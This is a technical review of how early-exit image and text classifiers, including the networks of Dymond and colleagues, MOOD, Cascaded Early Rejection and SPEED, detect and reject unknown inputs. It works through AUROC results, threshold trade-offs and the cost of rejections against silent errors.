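| | Close to the training images | Far from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| **Low entropy** | label | label |
| **High entropy** | go to the next branch | reject |

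The top right cell is the dangerous one. The tractor that the three-class branch classified as a bus, with a confidence of 0.987, has an entropy of about 0.08. With an exit threshold of 0.1, step 2 labels it and stops, and step 3 never runs. The branch never checks the tractor's distance from the training images, so the label would be the same however large that distance was, and tightening the distance threshold wouldn't help. Only lowering the exit threshold or checking the distance before labeling would help.

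In the published algorithm, the entropy check comes first because it takes little compute and can spare the network a search through the training images. In the doctoral thesis that followed, *Progressive Intelligence for Low-Power Devices* (Dymond, 2024), the algorithm computes the distance before either check but still accepts a confident branch's label without comparing the distance with its threshold. That comparison might have stopped the label, and it would take no further search.

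The other weakness is that step 5 labels every picture that reaches it. A picture gets there only if, at all four earlier branches, it was too uncertain to label and too close to the training images to reject. The network has the least basis for a decision about these pictures. The thesis version also computes the last branch's confidence, "for completeness", but doesn't compare it with anything. The network of Dymond and colleagues still improves on the plain exit rule, because branch 4 can reject pictures that are far from the training images.

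Dymond and colleagues use entropy to measure what they call aleatoric uncertainty and distance to measure epistemic uncertainty. These correspond roughly to the grounds for ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. But in this algorithm, ambiguity only sends a picture to a deeper branch. A picture that is still ambiguous at branch 4 gets a label, so the network has novelty rejection but no ambiguity rejection. Returning −1 in step 5 would add ambiguity rejection, but the network would then refuse some difficult known pictures that branch 4 would have labelled correctly.

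### How well each branch detects unknown images

To test the distance check by itself, Dymond and colleagues measured how well it separated known from unknown images at each branch. These are the AUROC values:

| Branch | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

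Branch 1 is only somewhat better than guessing at telling known images from unknown ones. In the paper's plots, the distances of known and unknown images together span about 0.03 at branch 1, and the two groups largely overlap. By branch 4 they span about 0.10 and overlap much less. In a test with up to 150 neighbours, using more than 50 helped branch 1 somewhat but made little difference at later branches.

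House numbers are an exception to the pattern that deeper branches do better. Branch 2 separates them best, at 0.95, and branch 4 is clearly worse. Dymond and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the middle layers still represent simple edges and strokes, which distinguish digits from photographs of animals and vehicles, while later layers mainly keep what helps choose among the ten known classes.

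The abstract's claim of an AUROC above 0.9 on most datasets is generous. Even with the best branch for each dataset, only SVHN is clearly above 0.9, while textures reach 0.90, Tiny-ImageNet 0.89 and CIFAR-100 0.85. The last branch gets 0.88 on SVHN and 0.90 on textures, whereas Sun and colleagues got 0.95 on both with a comparable network without early exits, a ResNet-18 with standard training. Training four branches together may have made the final embedding less suitable for detecting unknown inputs, but neither paper tests this.

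Detection was even weaker when the experimenters swapped the datasets, training on CIFAR-100 and treating CIFAR-10 as unknown. The AUROC was 0.59 at branches 1 and 2, 0.62 at branch 3 and 0.75 at branch 4. On textures, branch 1 scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Training images from 100 classes probably cover more of the space of possible pictures than images from ten, so an unknown image is less likely to be far from all of them.

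Poor detection at branch 1 would matter less if that branch were rarely confident about unknown images. The early branches tended to give less confident answers for three of the four collections, but many textures got a confident answer at branch 1. The distance check at branch 1 separates textures better than it does the other unknown images, at 0.69, but the algorithm stops before that check when the branch is confident.

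The study also covers adversarial images, which are known images altered to fool the classifier. The attack shifts each pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction would increase the classifier's error. At ε = 0.03, no branch had an AUROC above 0.63. At ε = 0.3, which ruins the classifier's accuracy, branch 1 was the best detector at 0.96 and branch 4 the worst at 0.88. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, however, branch 1 reached only 0.53 at the same strength, so its success on CIFAR-10 can't be relied on. The images were altered to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the distance check could try to fool that too, and Dymond and colleagues leave more advanced attacks to future work.

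### What "conservative" means here

An operator of this network chooses two settings, the exit threshold for entropy and the percentile for distance. In the experiments, the two change together. As the entropy requirement becomes stricter, so that fewer pictures get an early label, the distance threshold moves from the chosen percentile towards the 100th, where the network rejects almost nothing. Dymond and colleagues describe both thresholds as becoming more "stringent and conservative", and call the 90th percentile, which rejects the most, the "least stringent" threshold.

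They seem to use "conservative" for a network that rarely stops early, whether to label or to reject. In discussions of safety, the word usually describes a network that rejects when in doubt. This difference could mislead an engineer worried about hasty labels into tightening the entropy requirement to reduce silent misclassifications. Because the thresholds are linked, the network would then label and reject fewer pictures early, and the rest would get a label at branch 4. At the strictest setting, nothing exits early and every unknown picture gets the label of a known class.

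Dymond and colleagues describe the 99th-percentile threshold as rejecting at most 1% of known images, which is right for one branch. Wrongful rejections add up across branches, so with four checks the total could approach 4%.

### What stricter rejection buys

The most useful results for an operator show how many unknown images the network rejects for a given loss of accuracy on known ones. In the table below, "accuracy kept" is relative to the network's best accuracy, so keeping 99% of a 95% accuracy leaves about 94%. Each row uses the percentile that rejected the most CIFAR-100 images at that accuracy.

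| Known accuracy kept | Percentile | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100th | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99th | 13.4% | 22.1% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| 95% | 95th | 42.3% | 57.2% | 74.1% | 66.8% |
| 90% | 90th | 62.0% | 75.6% | 90.4% | 82.2% |

If the operator won't give up any accuracy, the network rejects almost no unknown images. The paper's conclusion reports detection of up to about 90%, the SVHN figure in the bottom row. That figure is for pictures of digits, when the operator is willing to lose a tenth of the correct answers on known images.

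The network rejects textures most often at the mild setting, but rejects SVHN images more often than textures at the stricter ones. Confident early labels might explain this, because no distance threshold can reject a texture that branch 1 has already labelled. It might also just reflect how well branch 2 separates house numbers. The study reports only total rejections, not how many of the missed images were labelled early and how many at the end, so it doesn't show how much each weakness of the algorithm contributes.

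If the network received 10,000 pictures, of which 500 were unknown and resembled CIFAR-100, then at its best accuracy of 95% it would correctly label 9,025 of the 9,500 known pictures.

| Known accuracy kept | Unknowns rejected | Unknowns given a known label | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67 | 433 | 90 |
| 95% | 212 | 288 | 451 |
| 90% | 310 | 190 | 903 |

Moving from 99% to 95% catches 145 more unknown pictures and loses 361 more correct answers. This is worthwhile if a silent error is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a lost answer (361/145). Moving from 95% to 90% catches only 98 more and loses about 451, so a silent error has to be at least 4.6 times as bad. Going from no rejection to the 99% setting loses the fewest correct answers for each unknown picture caught, about 1.4.

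These prices depend heavily on how common unknown pictures are. If only 100 of the 10,000 are unknown, moving from 99% to 95% catches 29 more of them and loses 376 more correct answers, so the break-even cost rises from 2.5 to about 13. In general, if *u* is the share of unknown pictures, this step pays when a silent error costs more than

((1 − *u*) / *u*) × (0.95 × 0.04) / 0.29

times as much as a lost answer. Here 0.95 is the network's accuracy on known pictures, 0.04 is the extra share of correct answers it loses, and 0.29 is the extra share of unknown pictures it catches. The next table gives the result for several values of *u*, along with the same calculation for the step from 95% to 90%.

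| Share of unknown pictures | Break-even cost, 99% to 95% | Break-even cost, 95% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 13 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 131 | 242 |

The top row shows the mixture used in the experiments, where half the pictures are unknown. Strict rejection is worthwhile there even if a silent error does far less harm than a lost answer. The bottom row applies to a camera for which one picture in a thousand shows an unknown object, and there the same setting makes sense only if a silent error is more than a hundred times as bad as a lost answer. When 1% of pictures are unknown, an operator who considers a silent error 20 times as bad should accept the move to 95%, but not the move to 90%. An operator can't make these decisions without an estimate of *u*, which a balanced laboratory test doesn't provide.

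The break-even point also depends on the kind of unknown picture. If the 500 unknown pictures resembled house numbers, the first of those moves would break even at about 1.5 instead of 2.5. The break-even point is nearly 6 for the network trained on CIFAR-100 when the unknown pictures come from CIFAR-10. That network classified only about 73% of its known pictures correctly.

A "lost answer" can be a known picture that the network rejected but would have labelled correctly, or one that a branch answered too early and got wrong. The results don't separate the two, although their harms are very different. A rejected picture goes to a person, while a wrong label goes unnoticed, much like a label on an unknown picture. Suppose a wrong label is equally harmful on known and unknown pictures, and 5% of pictures are unknown. If a fifth of the extra lost answers are wrong labels, the move from 99%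 to 95% is worthwhile only when a wrong label is at least about four times as bad as a rejection. If more than about 40% are wrong labels, the move is never worthwhile, because the network then creates more wrong labels than it prevents. Anyone adopting the method would have to count rejections and errors separately on their own pictures.

### How much power the rejections save

Rejecting an unknown picture at branch 2 avoids the computation of the later layers. An operator can either keep the average computation per picture lower or return it to its original level by requiring more certainty before giving known pictures an early label. With the 99th percentile, Dymond and colleagues report peak power savings of 5% to 10%, depending on the collection of unknown pictures, or peak accuracy gains of 9 to 14 percentage points at equal power. With the 90th percentile, the savings reach 23% to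 31%.

These figures also come from tests in which half the pictures were unknown, and not all of the saving comes from that half. One of the adversarial tests used ε = 0, which leaves every picture unaltered, so all of its images were ordinary known ones. The peak power saving at the 90th percentile was still 12%, which the network must have achieved by refusing known pictures. This helps battery life but creates extra work for whoever has to look at the refused pictures, and the power figures leave that work out.

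They also leave out the search for the nearest neighbours. Dymond acknowledges in the thesis that the results treat this computation as negligible, and that it grows with the length of the embedding (64 to 512 numbers, depending on the branch) and the number of stored images (given as 5,000). Comparing one 512-number embedding with 5,000 others takes about 2.6 million multiplications, under 1% of the roughly 550 million operations in the full network. Comparing it with all 50,000 images in the standard CIFAR-10 training set would take about 26 million, or nearly 5%, at that branch alone. This is as large as the peak saving on CIFAR-100 with the 99th percentile.

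The computing requirements look manageable, though. Sun and colleagues found that storing embeddings for a random 1% of the ImageNet training images worked about as well as storing them for all the images. This cut the total time per picture from 10.3 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for softmax confidence. For the early-exit network, Dymond similarly suggests using shorter embeddings and a selection of representative images. On a small device, the memory needed for the embeddings may be a tighter limit than the arithmetic.

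### What later work has retested

No independent group seems to have published a retest of this network. The thesis reports the same experiments, so it adds explanation but no new evidence on unknown images. Dymond and colleagues released their code and the trained CIFAR-10 network, so a retest wouldn't be difficult. The most informative retest would record the branch at which each unknown picture got its label. It would also use larger pictures, since all results so far come from one architecture and images 32 pixels wide. Dymond and colleagues expect other architectures to behave similarly because earlier studies of early exits found little variation between them, but those studies concerned ordinary classification.

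Other researchers have tested parts of the design separately, and the distance check has worked in different fields. *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) found that it beat softmax confidence by a large margin on aerial and satellite scenes. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) applied it to networks that outline structures in medical images. Both papers run the check on the embedding of a complete network or encoder, so they support using it at branch 4 but provide little evidence on whether a shallow embedding is good enough.

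*Window Based Early Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia, 2023) tested early stopping combined with the detection of unknown images on larger, ImageNet-scale data. It measured both the detection of unknown images and the combined task of rejecting unknown images and likely errors. But its exits lie between whole networks. The system runs one complete classifier, and if that isn't enough, it runs another and combines their answers. Even the earliest exit therefore has a full-depth network behind it, so the weak separation that Dymond and colleagues found at branch 1 doesn't arise in the same form.

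Work on branches inside a single network has mostly returned to using confidence to decide when to exit. *Beyond Greedy Exits* trains an additional small network to estimate how reliable each branch's confidence is, then uses the estimate to adjust the exit threshold when the incoming pictures change. This could catch some confident mistakes, but it only improves the decision about when to answer, and the network still needs a way to reject a picture that has no correct label. *UniExit* (2026), a system for running early-exit models on small devices, describes image classifiers that still exit on confidence alone.

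## Detecting unknown images at different depths

In the network of Dymond and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance detected most unknown images best at branch 4, but images of house numbers best at branch 2. If the best depth varies with the kind of image, a system could choose one branch for each image instead of trying every branch in turn. Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021) had already built such a system in *MOOD*. It chooses a branch before the network runs, then uses that branch to label or reject the image.

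### Choosing a branch by compressed size

MOOD chooses the branch by how small the picture becomes under lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. Compression works well on predictable pixels, so a white digit on a black background needs few bits and a leafy street needs many. The system divides the compressed size *L*(*x*) by the largest size among the known images, *L*max, multiplies by the number of branches *k*, and rounds up:

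branch = min(⌈*k* · *L*(*x*) / *L*max⌉, *k*)

With five branches, a picture that compresses to 30% of the maximum size gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which rounds up to branch 2. A picture with a larger compressed size than any known one goes to the last branch. Lin and colleagues wanted a rule with no learned parts because the usual guide, a branch's confidence, comes from a model trained only on known images.

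Only one branch decides on each image, so the shares of unknown images that different branches accept don't compound the way they do when several branches can label an image in turn.

### Making the branches' scores comparable

The chosen branch computes an energy score from its raw class scores *f*₁ to *f*C, where *C* is the number of known classes:

*E*(*x*) = −log(e^*f*₁ + e^*f*₂ + … + e^*f*C)

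MOOD uses −*E*, which is high when at least one class fits the picture well. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 1 give a −*E* of 6.01. Scores of 1, −4 and −4 give the same softmax probabilities but a −*E* of 1.01. Energy can therefore help detect a picture that fits every class badly, but not a picture of a tractor whose raw scores are the same as those of a bus.

Energies from different branches are hard to compare. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the scores of known images shifted considerably from one branch to the next, so a single threshold would have been too strict at some branches and too lenient at others. Lin and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the branch's average over known images:

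adjusted score = −*E*ᵢ(*x*) − (average of −*E*ᵢ over known images)

Suppose the average score is 8 at branch 2 and 14 at branch 5. A picture that scores 9 at branch 2 is one point above average, and a picture that scores 11 at branch 5 is three points below. The second picture has the higher raw score, but the first looks more familiar when each score is compared with the average for its branch.

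The justification treats each branch as a probability model of pictures. The log-probability of a picture at branch *i* is −*E*ᵢ(*x*) − log *Z*ᵢ, where *Z*ᵢ is the sum of e^(−*E*ᵢ) over every possible picture. Nobody can compute that sum, but it is the same for every picture at a given branch, so subtracting the branch's average score from a picture's score cancels it. The difference measures how much more or less probable the picture is, on a log scale, than a typical known picture at that branch.

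MOOD can then use one threshold for all branches, set so that 95% of known images pass. The adjustment aligns the branches' average scores but not their spreads, so a branch whose scores vary widely may still reject a disproportionate share of known images. The share of unknown images accepted fell modestly, from 60.4% to 57.1% with CIFAR-100 as the known data and from 30.1% to 28.3% with CIFAR-10.

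### What each branch detects

Lin and colleagues tested MOOD on a five-branch MSDNet, a network designed for early exits. The unknown images came from ten collections, ranging from handwritten digits and greyscale pictures of clothing to photographs of rooms and landscapes. For comparison, they also sent every picture to the same branch. These are the averages over the ten collections, with CIFAR-100 as the known data:

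| Branch used | AUROC | Unknowns accepted (FPR95) | Known-class accuracy | Operations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.777 | 70.8% | 65.4% | 27 |
| 2 | 0.831 | 57.2% | 71.2% | 52 |
| 3 | 0.847 | 57.8% | 74.3% | 69 |
| 4 | 0.853 | 57.1% | 75.1% | 88 |
| 5 | 0.845 | 59.2% | 75.4% | 105 |
| Chosen by MOOD | 0.851 | 57.1% | 75.3% | 79 |

Branch 1 is clearly the worst at both classifying known images and detecting unknown ones. Accuracy on known images keeps rising through the last branch, but detection hardly improves after branch 3 and drops slightly at branch 5.

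MOOD detects unknown images about as well as branch 4 alone, with 10% fewer operations. The paper reports that MOOD saves an average of 22% of the computation compared with always running the full network, and 71% on the plainest collection. MOOD is therefore mainly a way to save computation. Choosing a branch at random gave an AUROC of 0.830 and accepted 60.8% of unknown images, so the compressed-size rule improved on random choice by less than four percentage points.

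At an FPR95 of 57.1%, MOOD gives a known label to 571 of every 1,000 unknown images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the figure was about 28%. The paper lists a "safety guarantee against OOD examples" among MOOD's benefits, but neither figure supports that claim. The CIFAR-10 figure also counts some accepted images of known classes as errors, because STL10, one of the ten collections used as unknown images, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

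On harder tasks, an operator also has to consider errors on known images. If the CIFAR-100 network received 10,000 pictures, of which 500 were unknown, it would label about 286 of the unknown ones. It would also mislabel at least 1,875 known ones, even if it would have mislabeled every known picture it rejected. Better detection of unknown images would therefore not prevent most of this classifier's errors.

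Lin and colleagues also tried a seemingly stricter rule, which checks the branches in order, rejects an image at the first one where its score is too low, and accepts it only if it passes all five. This rule accepted 66.4% of unknown images, more than random choice did. This is probably because wrongful rejections add up over the five checks, so each check has to be more lenient to keep 95% of known images overall, and this leniency let in more unknown images than the extra checks caught.

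### Plain pictures and off-target objects

The compressed-size rule works best on plain unknown images. In the tests, an early branch detected greyscale clothing best, while later branches did better on detailed scenes. The first few layers already represent differences between a grey shirt on an empty background and a colour photograph, and the rule sends the shirt image to a branch near those layers because its compressed size is small.

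An image of a tractor at a junction compresses to roughly the same size as an image of a car at the same junction, because most of the bits describe the road, the trees and the buildings. The rule therefore sends both to the same branch, where only the energy score can separate them. In a further test with CIFAR-10 as the known data, MOOD's AUROC was 0.96 for house numbers, 0.88 for celebrity faces and 0.84 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the known ones. JEM, an older energy-based model that does not choose among branches, reached 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

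Choosing the depth by file size can also send a known object to the wrong branch. Fog removes fine detail, so a bus in fog may compress to a smaller file than a bus in sunshine and go to a shallower branch, which is less accurate. Sensor noise compresses badly, so a noisy picture goes deeper even if the noise would have been easy to detect in the first layer.

Later studies support the idea that shallow layers help with far unknown classes and do little for near ones. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, record the range of values that each measurement inside a network takes on groups of similar training images. A new picture's score is the number of measurements that fall outside the range. They started with the layer just before the classifier and added progressively earlier ones. The AUROC values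 with CIFAR-100 as the known data moved in opposite directions:

| Layers measured | Far unknowns | Near unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Layer before the classifier only | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Plus one earlier layer | 0.847 | 0.777 |
| Plus two | 0.880 | 0.775 |
| Plus three | 0.900 | 0.771 |
| Plus four | 0.899 | 0.762 |

With CIFAR-10, far detection rose from 0.925 to 0.955 while near detection stayed at about 0.90. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near unknown images share small-scale patterns, such as edges, colours and textures, with the known ones. Tractors and cars, for example, both have tyres, glass and painted metal. Measurements of these details can't distinguish the two, and they add noise to the measurements that do distinguish them.

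*Catalyst* (2026) found the same overlap in a larger network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the first three of its four stages, activation statistics for known and unknown images largely overlapped. Only the last stage separated them better, as it did for every collection of unknown images and every architecture in the study.

Early layers are good at detecting changed conditions. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed an energy score at every layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, then tested it on CIFAR-10 images with simulated weather, blur and noise. For fog, the score had an AUROC of 0.71 at the final layer and 0.97 at the best hidden layer. Whether this helps depends on what the operator wants to reject. If a network was trained on buses but not tractors, a detector at a shallow branch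 may be more likely to reject a bus in fog, which the network might still have classified correctly, than a tractor in clear weather, which it can't classify correctly.

### Early gates that can only reject

If shallow layers are poor at identifying objects but good at detecting unusual signals, a designer could let them reject pictures but not label them. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) base Cascaded Early Rejection on this idea in *Halt the Hallucination*. They criticize MOOD for using the same shallow features to both label and reject pictures. In their design, a picture passes through a series of gates, any of which can reject it, and only the classifier at the end of the network can label it.

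The first gate measures fine detail in the output of the first layers using a Laplacian filter, which responds strongly where neighbouring values differ sharply. The gate then averages the logarithm of the response over the most active channels. This average usually falls within a certain range for photographs of known objects, so the gate rejects images whose average falls outside it.

A later gate uses a version of the energy score that ignores how strongly the network responds. Intermediate layers can react strongly to edges and noise, and ordinary energy would treat a strong reaction as a sign of familiarity. Peng and colleagues therefore keep only the direction of the embedding *z*, and compare it with the average direction *μ*ⱼ of each known class:

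*E*(*z*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*κ*ⱼ · *z*ᵀ*μ*ⱼ / ‖*z*‖)

Here *κ*ⱼ adjusts for how tightly the images of class *j* cluster around their average. Doubling every number in *z* leaves the score unchanged, so a noisy image can't pass just because it produces large values in *z*.

The strongest competitor in their CIFAR-100 tests was PALM, a detector that represents each class by several typical points. These are the shares of unknown images each system accepted at the usual 95% setting:

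| Unknown images | PALM | Cascaded Early Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34.5% | 0.05% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 41.6% | 24.6% |
| Textures | 44.1% | 26.5% |
| Average | 33.6% | 22.8% |

Handwritten digits account for more than half of the improvement in the average. The system is slightly worse on Places365, where it accepts seven in ten unknown scenes, and the tests include no collection of unknown objects that resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the average fell only from 13.1% to 12.9%, and a nearest-neighbour detector did slightly better at 12.5%. These results suggest that early gates are useful against unusual signals, but give little reason to expect them to detect an unknown object that resembles a known one, such as a tractor.

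Peng and colleagues also degraded known CIFAR-100 images to imitate faulty equipment and bad conditions. The system accepted 3.3% of images with dead pixels or stripes, 5.8% of those with simulated fog and low light, and 28.3% of those with transmission damage. PALM accepted 25.6% of the images with dead pixels or stripes. The paper reports an average of 48.5% for PALM across the three tests, but PALM's three results average 31.7%, so the gap between the system and PALM is smaller than in the paper's summary figures.

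Rejecting striped pictures from a broken sensor is clearly useful. Rejecting about 94% of known objects in fog or low light is harder to judge, because the test counts every such rejection as a success, even when the classifier would have identified the object correctly. The Thai clinics had the same problem with retinal photographs taken in bright rooms.

This design prevents shallow branches from giving confident wrong labels. But every known picture must reach the end to get a label, so the design loses the time that an early-exit network saves on easy known pictures. Peng and colleagues report 18% to 32% less computation, all of it from pictures that the gates reject. If 1% of a camera's pictures were unknown and the gates wrongly rejected 5% of the known ones, the saving could not exceed about 6%. The final classifier also labels everything that gets past the gates, so any near unknown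 they miss is given a known class without warning.

### How much a better choice of depth could gain

Papers on this subject often report how well detection would work at the best depth. Researchers find that depth by testing every layer on labelled unknown images, which an operator doesn't have. In deployment, the depth has to be chosen by a rule that doesn't use such images, and this usually improves detection much less.

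Guglielmo and Masana call their ideal choice an oracle. For each unknown collection, it uses the hidden layer that works best. It also sets the direction of the test, because higher energy is supposed to indicate an unknown image, but some layers gave unknown images lower energy than known ones. They then tried three ways of combining the energies of all layers without using any unknown images. The best of these performed worse than the final layer alone on both near and far unknowns.

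The ideal choice of hidden layer didn't always beat the final layer either. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it reached 0.716 on near unknowns, compared with 0.809 for the final layer. Training can make hidden layers more useful, but it can also reduce accuracy on known images. When Guglielmo and Masana trained every convolutional layer to give low energy to CIFAR-10 images and high energy to example unknowns from ImageNet, the AUROC on far unknowns rose from 0.85 to 0.98, but accuracy on known images fell from 82.3% to 78.2%.

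Zhou and Akoglu (2026), in *When Less Compute Is More*, found a similar gap outside image classification. They studied three pretrained models that look for unusual rows in tables, such as records of system faults, by comparing each row with a set of reference rows. Stopping at the best layer for each dataset improved AUROC by 4.7% to 7.3% on average over running the full model, but the best layer varied widely between datasets. They trained a small additional network to choose the layer, using synthetic data with known outliers. On real datasets with clean reference rows, it achieved between 0% and 45% of the gain from using the best layer, depending on the model and benchmark.

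The table below compares AUROC values from the three studies. The ideal value in the first row comes from the single MOOD branch that performed best in hindsight, so choosing the best branch separately for each collection could give a somewhat higher value. OddBench and OvRBench contain 690 and 755 real tables, respectively, and their figures are for OutFormer, one of the three models.

| Test | Full depth | Ideal depth | Deployable rule |
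|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten unknown collections | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10, near unknowns | 0.876 | 0.903 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10, far unknowns | 0.912 | 0.960 | 0.890 |
| OddBench | 0.740 | 0.802 | 0.761 |
| OvRBench | 0.709 | 0.756 | 0.730 |

The reason for the gains on tables may not apply to images. Zhou and Akoglu trace much of the benefit to outliers hidden among the reference rows. Deeper layers rely more on the reference rows most similar to the row being tested, so an outlier starts to look normal if the references include a very similar one. An ordinary image classifier has no reference rows, but a nearest-neighbour detector stores training images, and a few unlabelled tractors among them could have a similar effect. The warning against choosing one exit depth on a benchmark and assuming that it suits every site still applies to images.

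One deployable rule has improved detection of near unknowns, but it requires running the whole network. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven kinds of large pretrained vision model and found that the final layer was usually the best single layer. Averaging its score with those of a few earlier layers often worked better. Their rule for choosing the layers is to run unlabelled known images through the model and pick the combination whose scores cluster most tightly. This takes about 50 seconds and requires no unknown images.

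With CLIP and the ImageNet classes, the method lowered the average share of far unknowns accepted from 42.3% to 30.7%. The share fell from 57.3% to 25.5% for textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% for one collection of scenes. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that choosing the layers at random did about as well on average, though much less consistently. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from averaging several layers rather than from finding the right ones. The best combination of layers also differed between sets of known classes.

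The method still accepted 74.8% of near unknowns, down from 85.1%. Because every combination includes the final layer, no image could exit early.

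## Checking for rejection before a branch may answer

In the early-exit network of Dymond and colleagues, a confident branch labels a picture before the network checks how far it lies from the training images. If the check came first, every early answer would have to pass it. SPEED, the system Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) present in *Know What You Don't Know*, does check first. At each layer, a small extra classifier predicts whether the input is hard, and the branch may answer only if the prediction is that it isn't. They developed SPEED mainly for text tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but also tested it on images.

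Judging difficulty before the exits is a slightly older idea. In *Resource-Constrained Edge AI with Early Exit Prediction*, Dong, Mao and Zhang (2022) designed a small module that picks out hard inputs and sends them past the early branches to save computation. SPEED instead sends hard inputs out of the network to an expert, either a person or a larger model.

### Two thresholds and an exception at the last layer

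The main version of SPEED starts from BERT, a widely used language model with 12 layers. Each layer has a branch and a deferral classifier, which turns the layer's output into a hardness score between 0 and 1. At every layer except the last, the system does the following:

1. Compute the hardness score. If it is at or above the deferral threshold *β*, reject the input and stop.
2. Otherwise, compute the branch's confidence, which is its highest class probability. If it is at or above the exit threshold *α*, return the label and stop.
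3. Otherwise, go to the next layer.

The last layer labels the input if its branch's confidence reaches *α* and rejects it if not, whatever the hardness score.

One of the paper's examples is the review "I was really excited about this film, but I was wrong." The review is negative, but the network's average confidence that it was positive was 0.96, and its hardness score was 0.87. With *α* at 0.90 and *β* at 0.65, a network that checked confidence first would call the review positive, while SPEED rejects it. The paper lists eight texts of this kind, with hardness scores from 0.79 to 0.91. Bajpai and Hanawal picked them as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the check misses a confident error.

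Unlike the network of Dymond and colleagues, SPEED therefore rejects an input that is still uncertain at the last branch. However, if that branch is confident but wrong, SPEED still outputs its label, even if the deferral classifier beside it would have scored the input as hard. Such cases may be rare because the input has already passed 11 hardness checks, but the paper doesn't report how many there are.

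Running the check first takes almost no computation here, unlike a nearest-neighbour search. Each deferral classifier for BERT has 768 weights, so the 12 classifiers have 9,216 in total, compared with about 110 million in BERT.

### How known examples become "hard"

Bajpai and Hanawal first train the network and its branches, then freeze them. For each training example, they average the probabilities that all the branches give to the true class. They label the lowest-averaging third of the examples "hard" and the rest "easy". They then train each deferral classifier to predict this label from its layer's output.

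Suppose a network for buses, bicycles and cars has three branches. If they give a picture of a bus probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 for "bus", the average is 0.94 and the picture is easy. If they give a picture of a bicycle only 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15 for "bicycle", the average is 0.15 and the picture is hard, even if every branch gave "car" a high probability. Confidence at run time can reveal that a branch has split its probability between two classes, but not that it has given a high probability to the wrong one. Averaging the probability of the true class, which is known in training, detects both problems. Bajpai and Hanawal decided against using the variation between branches, because a network that consistently gives the wrong class a high probability shows little variation.

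Each example gets one hardness label for the whole network, so an input may leave at layer 2 although layer 12 would have classified it correctly. The paper defends this by arguing that inputs given a confident wrong answer at an early layer are rarely classified correctly later. But a third of the training examples is a large share to label hard. The full BERT model misclassifies 10.6% of test inputs on average, so if its error rate on the training examples were similar, it would classify at least two thirds of the "hard" ones correctly.

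The paper also tries other shares. These are the results for SST-2, a collection of short film-review texts, with the price of each step worked out for 1,000 inputs:

| Share of training examples called hard | Selective risk | Coverage | Extra rejections per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 95.7% | |
| 33% | 3.5% | 95.4% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 3.2% | 90.2% | 11 |
| 66% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 11 |
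| 90% | 0.7% | 32.4% | 27 |

Going from 10% to 33% adds almost no rejections. Beyond 33%, each avoided error requires at least 11 more rejections, so by Chow's rule the stricter settings make sense only if a wrong label is at least 11 times as bad as a rejection.

Adjusting the thresholds is cheaper. In results that appear to be for the same dataset, lowering *β* from 0.75 to 0.55 costs about three extra rejections for each error avoided. Raising *α* from 0.85 to 0.95 costs about the same, because more inputs then reach the last layer, where the system rejects the uncertain ones. (One sentence in the paper has the effect of *β* backwards. A higher *β* means fewer rejections and more risk, as its own results show.)

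### What the extra checks add on ordinary text

Bajpai and Hanawal tested SPEED on eight text datasets. They compared it with other systems, including PABEE, which lets an input exit when successive branches agree. They added a rejection option to PABEE's last layer.

| System | Where it can reject | Selective risk | Coverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | nowhere | 10.6% | 100% | 1.00× |
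| BERT with rejection | last layer | 6.3% | 84.2% | 1.00× |
| PABEE with rejection | last layer | 6.8% | 85.7% | 1.71× |
| SPEED | every layer | 4.9% | 86.0% | 2.05× |

Out of 1,000 inputs, plain BERT mislabels 106. When it can reject inputs at the last layer, it rejects 158 and mislabels 53. SPEED rejects 140 and mislabels 42. Most of the improvement therefore comes from being able to reject at all. The halved risk reported in the abstract is relative to a model that never rejects, and rejection at the last layer already cuts that model's risk by about 40%.

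The gap between SPEED and last-layer rejection is also smaller than it looks. For IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, the paper prints two figures for each system, 5.2% and 8.2% for last-layer rejection and 3.9% and 6.9% for SPEED. Last-layer rejection's 6.3% average matches its higher IMDB figure, while SPEED's 4.9% average matches its lower one. If both averages use the higher figure, or both use the lower, the gap is about one percentage point instead of 1.4. A random forest, a separate small model that judges BERT's finished output, averages 5.4% when recalculated from the individual results, half a point above SPEED.

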